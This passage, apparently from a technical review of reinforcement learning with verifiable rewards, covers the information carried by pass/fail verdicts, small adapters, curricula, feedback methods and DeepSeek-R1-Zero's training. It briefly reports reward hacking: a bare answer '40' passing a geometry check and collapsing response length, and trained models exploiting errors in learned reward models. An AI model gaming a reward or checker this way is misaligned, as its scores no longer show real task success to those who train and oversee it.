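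Marek and Ryabinin trace the instability to an assumption behind every baseline, that the average of ∇log π is zero. This is true only when the rollouts come from the same model that computes the gradient. If every rollout earned a reward of 1, the average update should be zero, but a mismatch between the models makes it pull the trainer towards the sampler. The sampler then receives a new copy of the trainer's parameters, again with rounding errors or a delay, so the pull repeats and a small error grows with each step. They call this pull "drift". Subtracting the group average makes it smaller but does not remove it, because a promising half-finished solution still has a positive expected advantage. Drift also explains why, in their Countdown experiments, rewards of 1 and 0 were the only stable choice with a fixed set of rollouts but the least stable when a slightly altered copy of the model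 kept producing new ones.

The remedy, score centering, calculates the average of ∇log π at each token under the sampler's probabilities and subtracts it. The correction does not depend on which token the sampler drew, so it avoids the huge weights of importance sampling. Storing the sampler's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens is enough. In tests on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or beat methods based on importance sampling when the sampler ran at reduced precision, and its lead grew as the precision fell. When precision was only mildly reduced, uncorrected training did just as well over 800 steps. For stale rollouts, combining score centering with importance sampling worked better than importance sampling alone. Centering removes the drift but does not limit how far apart the trainer and sampler can move, so *Regularized Score Centering* (2026),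 a follow-up from November, adds a KL penalty that keeps the trainer close to the sampler.

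## How much information a pass or a fail carries

A verdict on a rollout has only two possible values, which limits how much a model can learn from it. Information theory measures that limit in bits. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits when it happens, so heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit and an event with a 1% chance carries 6.64 bits. The entropy of an uncertain result is the number of bits it carries on average. If a rollout passes with probability p, the entropy of the verdict is

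H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One verdict can reveal at most H(p) about anything else, such as the reference answer. The information it gives about the reference answer is the learner's uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the reference answer. The first term is at most H(p), and the second can't be negative.

Supervised training gives the model the answer itself. If the answer is a single token to which the model assigned probability p, it carries −log₂ p bits of information.

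| Pass rate p | One verdict, H(p) | Being told a one-token answer, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.64 bits of information, as much as being told the answer, but it happens on average only once in 100 attempts. A fail carries about 0.014 bits, because it was already 99% likely.

A learner who knows the right token can work out the verdict, so the verdict can't carry more information than the token. Above a pass rate of 0.5, the formulas seem to show otherwise. At 0.9, H(p) is 0.47 bits and −log₂ p is 0.15. But H(p) averages over passes and fails, while −log₂ p covers only the case in which the model's favorite token is right. In the other 10% of cases, learning the right token carries at least 3.32 bits, so the average over both cases is at least 0.47.

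### The limit for a whole episode

An episode is one complete attempt together with its feedback. These are rough upper limits for a solution with 10 steps and 300 tokens:

| Feedback | Upper limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Two possible verdicts |
| Preference | 1 bit per pair of responses | Two possible choices |
| Step labels | 10 bits | A right-or-wrong label on each of 10 steps |
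| Worked solution | About 300 bits | About 1 bit per token |

The last row uses an estimate from *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, 2025) that text usually carries about 1 bit per token for a trained language model. A model that knew nothing about language could get up to 16.6 bits per token from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Step labels carry less if the labeler stops at the first error, because only 11 results are then possible, or 3.5 bits.

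The article also proves that the limit on how much information a verdict carries still holds after the training algorithm turns the verdict into an update. In a policy-gradient update, ∇log π(y | x) depends only on the model and the rollout, so the advantage is the only part that can carry new information about the reward. If the advantage can take B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however many parameters the model has.

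This limit applies to policy-gradient methods, not to reinforcement learning in general. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict how its environment would respond could learn much more from each episode.

### Matching full fine-tuning with a small adapter

If verdicts supply so few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to store them. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank is the dimension they share. At rank 1, the two matrices are a single column and a single row.

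"LoRA Without Regret" describes a run that trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number, and training it reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. Results were similar on GSM8K and in a larger experiment on harder problems with Qwen3-8B. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, however, low-rank adapters learned more slowly than full fine-tuning once the data exceeded their capacity.

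Thinking Machines applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes. At most one bit per episode gives at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Schulman and colleagues predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

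The experiments are consistent with the bit count but don't show that the model absorbed 320,000 bits. That number is an upper limit, and results from an adapter with spare capacity can't show how much less the model absorbed.

### Improving a model with 13 parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the directions in which each frozen weight matrix has its strongest effect. It mixes those directions using fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients of the mixture. Many layers can share the same coefficients, so the whole update can be as small as a single trained number.

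One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, using four rollouts per problem and three passes through the data. With 13 trained parameters, stored in 26 bytes, GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

The run produced about 90,000 verdicts, but 26 bytes can hold only 208 bits, so almost all of the information available from the verdicts was either unnecessary for the gain or redundant.

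The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain. A table in the same paper lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2% and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, a version with 196 trained parameters averaged 53.2%, and a fully trained one averaged 55.2%. The untrained and fully trained figures come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may affect the comparison.

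Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. All their experiments were in mathematics, so other subjects may need larger updates.

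### Guaranteeing accuracy on new problems

A small update also makes it possible to prove something about accuracy on problems the model has never seen. There are at most 2^C different updates that a computer can describe in C bits. When C is small compared with the number of training problems, it is unlikely that any of these updates does well on all those problems by luck. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems is no lower than the measured training accuracy minus

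(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of rollouts used to measure accuracy on each one. With 500,000 problems, 64 rollouts and δ = 0.05, a 10,000-bit update costs about 9 percentage points. A million-bit update costs about 94 points, which leaves a guarantee that says almost nothing. As Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains in an account of the same work, the update has to fit into a few kilobytes.

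Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with RLVR and a standard adapter. They then used it as the teacher in on-policy distillation, where it scored each token that a student model generated. The student was the same base model with a TinyLoRA adapter, whose coefficients they rounded to five values. They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using between about 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems.

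Across the four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. A few kilobytes were therefore enough to store most of what RLVR had added in each subject. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to format answers, since the general-knowledge verifier accepted only answers in a specified format.

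The guarantee covers the compressed student but not its teacher, and it applies only to new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang have not shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy. Training the small adapter directly with RLVR lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average, so an update that fits in a few kilobytes can still be hard to find from verdicts alone.

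### Information per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. In pre-training, each token supplies at most about 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail on a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long, which Ord considers a reasonable length for a long chain, supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a software task that takes a million tokens, it supplies less than one bit for the whole million. Ord concludes that switching to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

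The gap is larger at low pass rates. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to learn one-token answers from scratch. Its initial pass rate is 1 in 100,000, at which a verdict carries 0.00018 bits and the correct answer carries 16.6 bits. If every tenfold increase in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute, four-fifths of the training needed to approach a perfect score happens below a pass rate of 10%, where a verdict carries less than half a bit. This would explain why RLVR needs a model that pre-training has already made fairly capable. The equal-compute assumption comes from scaling laws for pre-training, and reinforcement learning may follow a different curve.

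These arguments treat all bits as equally useful. One reply is that most of the bits in pre-training concern exact wording, which often doesn't affect whether an answer is right, while a correct verdict is entirely about the task. In Morris and colleagues' version of this argument, comparing rewards across rollouts filters out features that don't affect success, whereas supervised training on a worked solution has no rewards to compare and so has to treat all the solution's tokens as equally important. Ord also accepts that bits differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment is worth little.

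The two objectives differ by definition, but the rest of the reply is conjecture. One conjecture is that irrelevant bits in supervised training obscure the useful ones, and that this is why reinforcement learning can improve a model within a few hundred steps. If that were the whole explanation, fine-tuning on complete successful rollouts should do much worse than reinforcement learning, because it trains on every token, as other supervised training does. But RAFT, which fine-tunes this way, matched or outperformed PPO in the experiments described earlier. Another conjecture is that noise from unpredictable text limits how fine a distinction a model can learn in pre-training.

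Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning will produce deep skills in the areas it targets but fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The bit count is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because it measures the amount of information, not how widely a model can apply it.

### How many bits an answer contains

If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME, it contains at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. An exact-match verdict depends only on the response and the reference answer, so the verdicts on even a million rollouts reveal no more than about 10 bits about the answer. Once one rollout has passed, anyone who remembers its answer can predict every later verdict.

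The same limit applies to a whole training run. The proof in *LoRA Without Regret* limits how much new information each update can add to that from earlier updates, and together these additions can't exceed the total information in the reward. If all 10,000 problems in the MATH experiment had three-digit answers, that total would be at most about 100,000 bits, less than a third of the 320,000 bits calculated by counting rollouts.

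Guessing is a slow way to extract these bits. Yueksel (2026), in *Verification with Transfer*, proves that a learner with no other information needs up to 2^k − 1 checks to be certain of a k-bit answer. With 1,000 equally likely answers, it needs up to 999. Learning the last digit from an easier, related problem would leave 100 candidates, which take at most 99 checks. Yueksel also points out that an exact check is worth more than its one bit, because an accepted response is the answer the learner needs.

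A learner may receive enough information and still be unable to use it. Yueksel trained a small transformer on puzzles whose answers were combinations of hidden bits. With a fixed amount of training, it used all the information it received when the puzzles had 5 hidden dimensions and none of it when they had 11.

Later verdicts on a problem are still useful because they show which of the model's lines of reasoning lead to the right answer. A model could learn the answer "11" from a single pass, but it needs many verdicts to learn that expanding the bracket to 3x − 6 leads to 11 more often than expanding it to 3x − 2 does.

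In mathematics, even the 10 bits depend on how much computation the reasoner can do. The equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 already determines that x = 11. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would be certain of this before any check, so neither the reference answer nor the verdict would give it any information. A model is uncertain only because it has not worked out the answer reliably. Entropy doesn't distinguish this uncertainty, which comes from limited computation, from uncertainty due to a missing fact. AlphaProof, for example, learned from Lean's verdicts, even though they follow from axioms and rules fixed in advance and would give a reasoner with unlimited computing power no information.

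However, reasoning can't supply some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person. A model that doesn't know the date can only guess, so the information limit applies in full. Ord's estimate is therefore a sensible ceiling on how many new facts a model can learn from verdicts, but it doesn't limit how much the model can improve at reasoning from what it already knows.

### Graded scores and error messages

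A verifier can return more than a pass or a fail. A score with B levels carries up to log₂ B bits, so reporting how many of ten tests a program passed carries up to 3.5 bits. A 32-bit score could carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. More bits don't always lead to more learning. In the RiVER experiments, Qwen3-8B learned less from raw contest scores than from rankings computed from those scores.

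When a program crashes, the computer usually reports the type of error and the line where it happened. Ordinary RLVR reduces this to a zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message itself. In their method, SDPO, the model writes a program and receives the error message. The training software then adds the message to the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in the original program. The advantage of a token is

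log [π(token | problem, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | problem, earlier tokens)]

SDPO gives a negative advantage to tokens that look worse in light of the feedback, and an advantage near zero to tokens the feedback doesn't affect. GRPO would penalize them all equally. If another rollout in the group has solved the problem, SDPO includes that solution in the feedback.

On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the tests for training and all of them for the final evaluation, so the scores mostly measure progress on the training problems.

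Part of this lead comes from making better use of the same pass-or-fail verdicts. After 60 steps, SDPO scored 39.9% with only the error messages, 42.6% with only the model's own successful solutions, and 48.3% with both. A pass-or-fail verifier is enough to identify those successful solutions. In science and tool-use tasks with no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

The method also depends on how well the model interprets feedback. The gain was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that methods of this kind don't in general guarantee a higher average reward, and proposes an objective that does under certain assumptions.

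### Feedback in words

A written critique can describe what went wrong and how to fix it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that a critique often turns a wrong first attempt into a correct second one. Its method then trains the model to produce the improved answer without the critique. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that a model may also learn to follow bad advice. They add that no theory yet predicts when verbal feedback will help a model learn from fewer examples.

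*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by using written comments to guide new attempts while rewarding only the final answer. It trains a second model to comment on each step of a solution. When an attempt fails, this model identifies the first wrong step, and the policy tries again from that step and from each earlier one, with the comments in its prompt. If a comment is misleading and all the new attempts fail, their advantages are zero and the policy does not change.

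The comparison below gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. TANGO, the middle method, also trains a second model to judge steps, but converts that model's judgments into numbers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| GRPO, pass or fail only | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| TANGO, numerical step scores | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| STRIDE, written comments on steps | 51.1% | 36.0% |

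All three methods trained the policy for 200 steps, but TANGO and STRIDE also used compute on the second model. The comments account for only part of STRIDE's gain. On 500 MATH problems, GRPO scored 74.6%, restarting from several steps without comments scored 79.1%, and adding the comments raised this to 84.6%. GRPO has nothing to learn from on problems where every ordinary attempt has failed. On these problems, the full STRIDE method corrected 6.8% of the failures.

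Zhang and colleagues trained STRIDE's commenting model only on whether it correctly judged final answers, using the same reference answers that GRPO uses, so its comments contain no new information from people. STRIDE uses extra computation to find where a failed attempt went wrong, which a single verdict on the final answer cannot show.

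## Which problems give the model something to learn from

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all pass or all fail, because each reward equals the group's average, which makes every advantage zero.

For a problem with pass rate p and a group of G independent rollouts, the probability of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p^G is the chance that every rollout passes and (1 − p)^G the chance that every rollout fails.

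| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 10.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a pass rate of 99% wastes as many groups as one with a pass rate of 1%. The average pass rate of a problem set may not show how many groups are wasted. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but it has nothing to learn from.

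A model can solve many of the problems that produce only failures in a small group of samples. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a sample of competition-style training problems. Its pass@1 was 26.5%, but its pass@256 was 81.3%.

### Filtering problems by pass rate

The simplest remedy is to measure pass rates before training and drop problems that are too easy or too hard. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem from the base model and removed problems with either no correct responses or more than six. The measurement is needed only once, but 16 samples give a rough estimate. A problem with a 5% pass rate has a 44% chance of failing all 16 times and being dropped as impossible. The estimate also goes out of date as the model improves.

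*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling to filter problems during training. It discards problems whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch is full. Without this step, the updates become noisier as training progresses, because the model solves more problems on every attempt and each batch contains fewer it can learn from.

Dynamic sampling requires extra generation. If 60% of groups are uninformative, the sampler has to produce 2.5 groups for each one it keeps. *DAPO* reports little change in total training time, partly because the slowest responses already determined how long each step took, and partly because the model needed fewer steps. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute and did not improve accuracy with groups of eight. It argues that dynamic sampling can remove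 the correct responses from a group and leave the inferior ones. DAPO discards whole groups, so this result may come from a different implementation.

A curriculum changes the order or frequency of problems instead of just removing some. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes two examples. E2H Reasoner moves from easy tasks to hard ones. VCRL favors problems whose rewards vary most within a group of attempts, those with pass rates near 50%.

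### Spending more rollouts on hard problems

Dynamic sampling discards a hard problem whenever none of the responses in its group is correct, even if a few more attempts would have produced a correct one. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to the rare correct responses to hard problems. Xiong and colleagues generate more responses instead.

If a program samples a problem until the first success, it needs 1/p rollouts on average, where p is the pass rate. That is 4 rollouts at a pass rate of 25% and 100 at 1%. Giving each problem a number of rollouts proportional to 1/p amounts to maximizing the average of log p instead of p, because ∇log p = ∇p/p. Under that objective, raising one problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%.

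The most successful version of Reinforce-Ada samples up to 32 responses per problem, in rounds, and stops when it has enough correct and enough wrong ones. It then trains on a balanced selection of four. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 47.6% across four sets of mathematics problems. Plain GRPO averaged 45.3% with four responses per problem and 47.3% with 16, and DAPO averaged 45.9%.

Xiong and colleagues estimate that their method uses roughly 8 to 10 rollouts per problem, so its advantage over GRPO with 16 is that it needs fewer rollouts, rather than the 0.3-point difference in accuracy. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-rollout GRPO on this model, and 1.6 times as long on a 7-billion-parameter one. The number of rollouts fell as the model improved, then rose again after about 300 steps because failures had become hard to find.

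### Comparing levels of difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares training sets of different difficulty at an equal rollout budget. It labels a MATH training problem easy if the base model solved it in all eight attempts, medium if in some but not all, and hard if in none. (One passage also counts the easy problems as medium.) The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

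| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |
| Easy | 33.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| Hard | 31.9% | 35.4% | 19.7% |

The Qwen models scored clearly lower when trained on the hard problems than on the full set, by 5.8 and 11.2 points. The medium problems' lead over the full set is much less certain, because it is under one point for every model. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.67 points, which is more than the smallest model's entire lead. The paper also gives two scores for that model trained on the full set, 37.6% and 36.7%, so differences of a point may be noise. The DeepSeek model gained nothing from any of the sets.

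The paper also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The model scored 64.0% on 500 MATH test problems before training. After training, it scored between 65.0% and 68.6% with the easy problems, between 64.6% and 72.0% with the medium ones, and between 48.0% and 71.4% with the hard ones. Three of the hard problems never produced a reward. On others, lucky answers earned a reward. In one geometry problem, a response containing only the number 40 passed, and training on that problem shortened the average response from 511 tokens to 46.

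Some problems look hard because their reference answers are wrong. One asks for the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, but the reference answer, 41, is the cost for a single day, so the verifier marks the correct total, 574, as wrong. Filtering out problems where none of the model's answers are marked correct removes many such errors, along with problems that are merely difficult.

### When no attempt ever succeeds

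More rollouts can't help if the model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this case with a path-finding puzzle on a star graph, which has a central node with several branches. The prompt lists the connections and names the node at the end of one branch, and the model has to write out the path from the center to that node. With ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path during training.

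Dr. GRPO stayed at zero, as expected, but so did three methods designed for rare rewards. VinePPO scores each step by sampling several continuations before and after it and comparing their success rates, so if every continuation fails, every step scores zero. Rewarding Progress uses a second model to continue the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried second models that solved about 65% and 85% of the puzzles. Many steps then got non-zero scores, but the model in training often degenerated into repeating characters or words. The third method aims for at least one success among several attempts. It penalized failures so strongly that it caused the same kind of collapse.

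When half the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five nodes, a model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large puzzles as well. This required no change to the algorithm and no worked solutions. Other easy puzzles did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list of connections. Mixing all four sizes also worked, so the experimenters did not need to know in advance which size would help.

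Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the right puzzles teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back. They tested one small model on one kind of puzzle. It is not yet known whether the approach works in mathematics or programming, where easier problems that need the same skills are harder to find.

### Raising the pass rate with help

Training can also make a hard problem temporarily easier by including part of a solution in the prompt. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.7. Its pass rate is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and about 20% of groups of eight attempts are informative, meaning they contain both a pass and a fail. If the prompt includes the first five steps, the pass rate rises to 17%, and 77% of groups are informative.

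| Help | How it raises the pass rate | Does it need worked solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy hint | Names a technique to try | No |
| Rewritten problem | Gives the answer and asks for another quantity | No, only the reference answer |
| Partial solution | Leaves fewer steps to complete | Yes, for each problem it helps with |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Show a method or an unfamiliar notation | Yes, but a small set can serve many problems |
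| Fine-tuning on solutions before RLVR | Teaches the model to write similar solutions | Yes |
| Further pre-training on the subject | Adds knowledge and vocabulary | Not necessarily, though the text may contain them |

Rewriting turns the earlier algebra problem into one that gives x = 11 as the solution to 3(x − z) = 2x + 5 and asks for z, which is 2. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* rewrote its hard problems this way, and the smallest Qwen model then averaged 36.9% instead of 31.9%. Each number in a problem yields up to two new problems, so part of the gain may come from having more problems.

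*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) adds solved examples to some training prompts. At the start of training, a prompt has a 50% chance of including two examples. This chance falls steadily to zero, so the model has to learn to work without them. One test used Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The examples came from 50 verified programs, and the model had already been further pre-trained on Q.

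Before RLVR, the model solved none of the 136 test problems, and only 0.4% with examples in the prompt. Plain GRPO reached 5.0%, and GRPO with the temporary examples reached 26.3%. With plain GRPO, the model had mostly learned to write valid Q, since 89% of its programs were valid but few passed all the tests. Both runs gave partial reward for each test passed, rather than rewarding only programs that passed every test. When Agashe and colleagues used another algorithm, RLOO, the examples improved results on three puzzle tasks but worsened them on two.

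Strategy hints can be used without solutions. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a small language model suggests two techniques for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", and nobody checks whether they are suitable. About half the rollouts receive a hint. The hints are not available when people use the model, so an extra term in the objective also trains it to produce the successful responses from the original prompt alone.

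With eight rollouts per problem, this method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 48.9%. GRPO reached 45.4% with eight rollouts and 48.7% with 32, but the 32-rollout run used 2.9 times as much training compute as the method with hints. Randomly chosen hints worked better than those ranked as most useful, which suggests that their main benefit was variety. The model could already solve many of these problems, so the experiment doesn't show that hints help with problems it never solves. Lee and colleagues note that methods for that case, such as POPE, usually rely on full solutions, which are expensive to collect.

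### Problems the model writes for itself

A model can also write its own training problems and adjust their difficulty as it improves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve programming tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of these from the other two.

For example, the program might solve ax + b = cx + d for x. In the first type of task, the solver gets the program and the input 3, −6, 2, 5 and predicts the output, 11. In the second, it gets the program and the output 11 and finds an input that produces it. In the third, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description and writes the program.

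A code executor checks each proposal by running its program, which must finish without errors, return a result, avoid software packages listed as risky, and give the same output when run twice. That output becomes the reference answer, so nobody has to supply one. The executor also checks the solver's work. When the solver has to find an input, the executor accepts any input that makes the program give the right output. When the solver has to write a program, the executor tests it on examples the solver has not seen.

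The proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. Zhao and colleagues say that this favors tasks of moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest when the solver succeeds only once. The expected reward fits their description better, because very hard tasks usually produce no successes and therefore no reward. With eight attempts, the expected reward for a task with pass rate p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8. This is largest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%, and is only 0.07 when p is 1%.

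Training began with a single trivial program that returned its input. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, which was not part of this training. Its average of the two, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. However, several models trained on mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, the best of them 45.8%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 37.0%, so much of the mathematics gain may be ability that ordinary post-training also brings out. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-made problems.

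"Zero data" here means no external training problems. People still supplied the pre-trained model, the executor, the three types of task and the instructions for proposing them.

Later work found that the problems a model writes for itself tend to become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes questions that look different but exercise the same few skills, which narrows the training. It penalizes similarity to earlier questions and measures variety by the reasoning needed to solve them. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) notes that showing the proposer a few human-written examples delays the point at which progress stops, but also pulls the questions towards the topics of those examples.

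Self-training works even less well without an outside check such as the executor. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, gave models logic puzzles without the answers and had them judge their own solutions. Gemma 3 4B improved from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round of training on its own verdicts. A second round raised this to at most 43.3%, or to 53.2% when the verdicts were based on the true answers. The best result from any form of self-judging was 44.8%. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, much closer to the 53.6% it achieved when trained with true answers, but it needed several rounds of criticism and revision, which took a lot of computation.

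## Comparison with learning from worked solutions

Worked solutions can help RLVR get started, but a model can also learn to reason from them directly, without a verifier, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone could produce a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek then used worked solutions to build a better product from that model.

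### The loss at every token

SFT takes a problem x and a finished solution y, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens in the solution. Suppose the solution contains "3x − 6". The token "6" adds 0.51 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The update raises the raw score of "6" in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so it raises the scores of tokens the model was unlikely to write the most.

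Training on worked solutions makes the same update as a policy gradient with an advantage of +1 on every token, except that the model did not generate the text. The model learns exactly what to write after a prefix such as "3x −", information that a pass or fail does not provide.

Worked solutions can come from people, from the model's own successful attempts (as in STaR), or from a stronger model. Learning from a stronger model's output is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that human solutions are not ideal for teaching reasoning because they often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them.

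Distillation takes a lot of text. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 problems with solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The article estimates from the trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

### Copied text and the model's own text

During SFT, the model always continues from a correct solution that someone else began. When it solves a problem itself, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each step of writing something the teacher never would. Over 100 steps, the chance of this happening at least once is 63%. After that, the model is continuing from text unlike its training data, which makes further errors more likely. RLVR avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its own rollouts.

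Training a model on its own responses can make it worse if the responses stay fixed. Thinking Machines Lab sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. On average, such training should change nothing, yet the model became worse at following instructions. A possible explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model a little. After that, the stored responses come from an earlier version of the model.

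### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each in its own tags.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags. An answer matcher checked mathematics, test cases checked programs, and science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided learned reward models because the models being trained tend to exploit their errors in large-scale training.

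Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts per question. The penalty for moving away from the reference model had a small coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 tokens after that.

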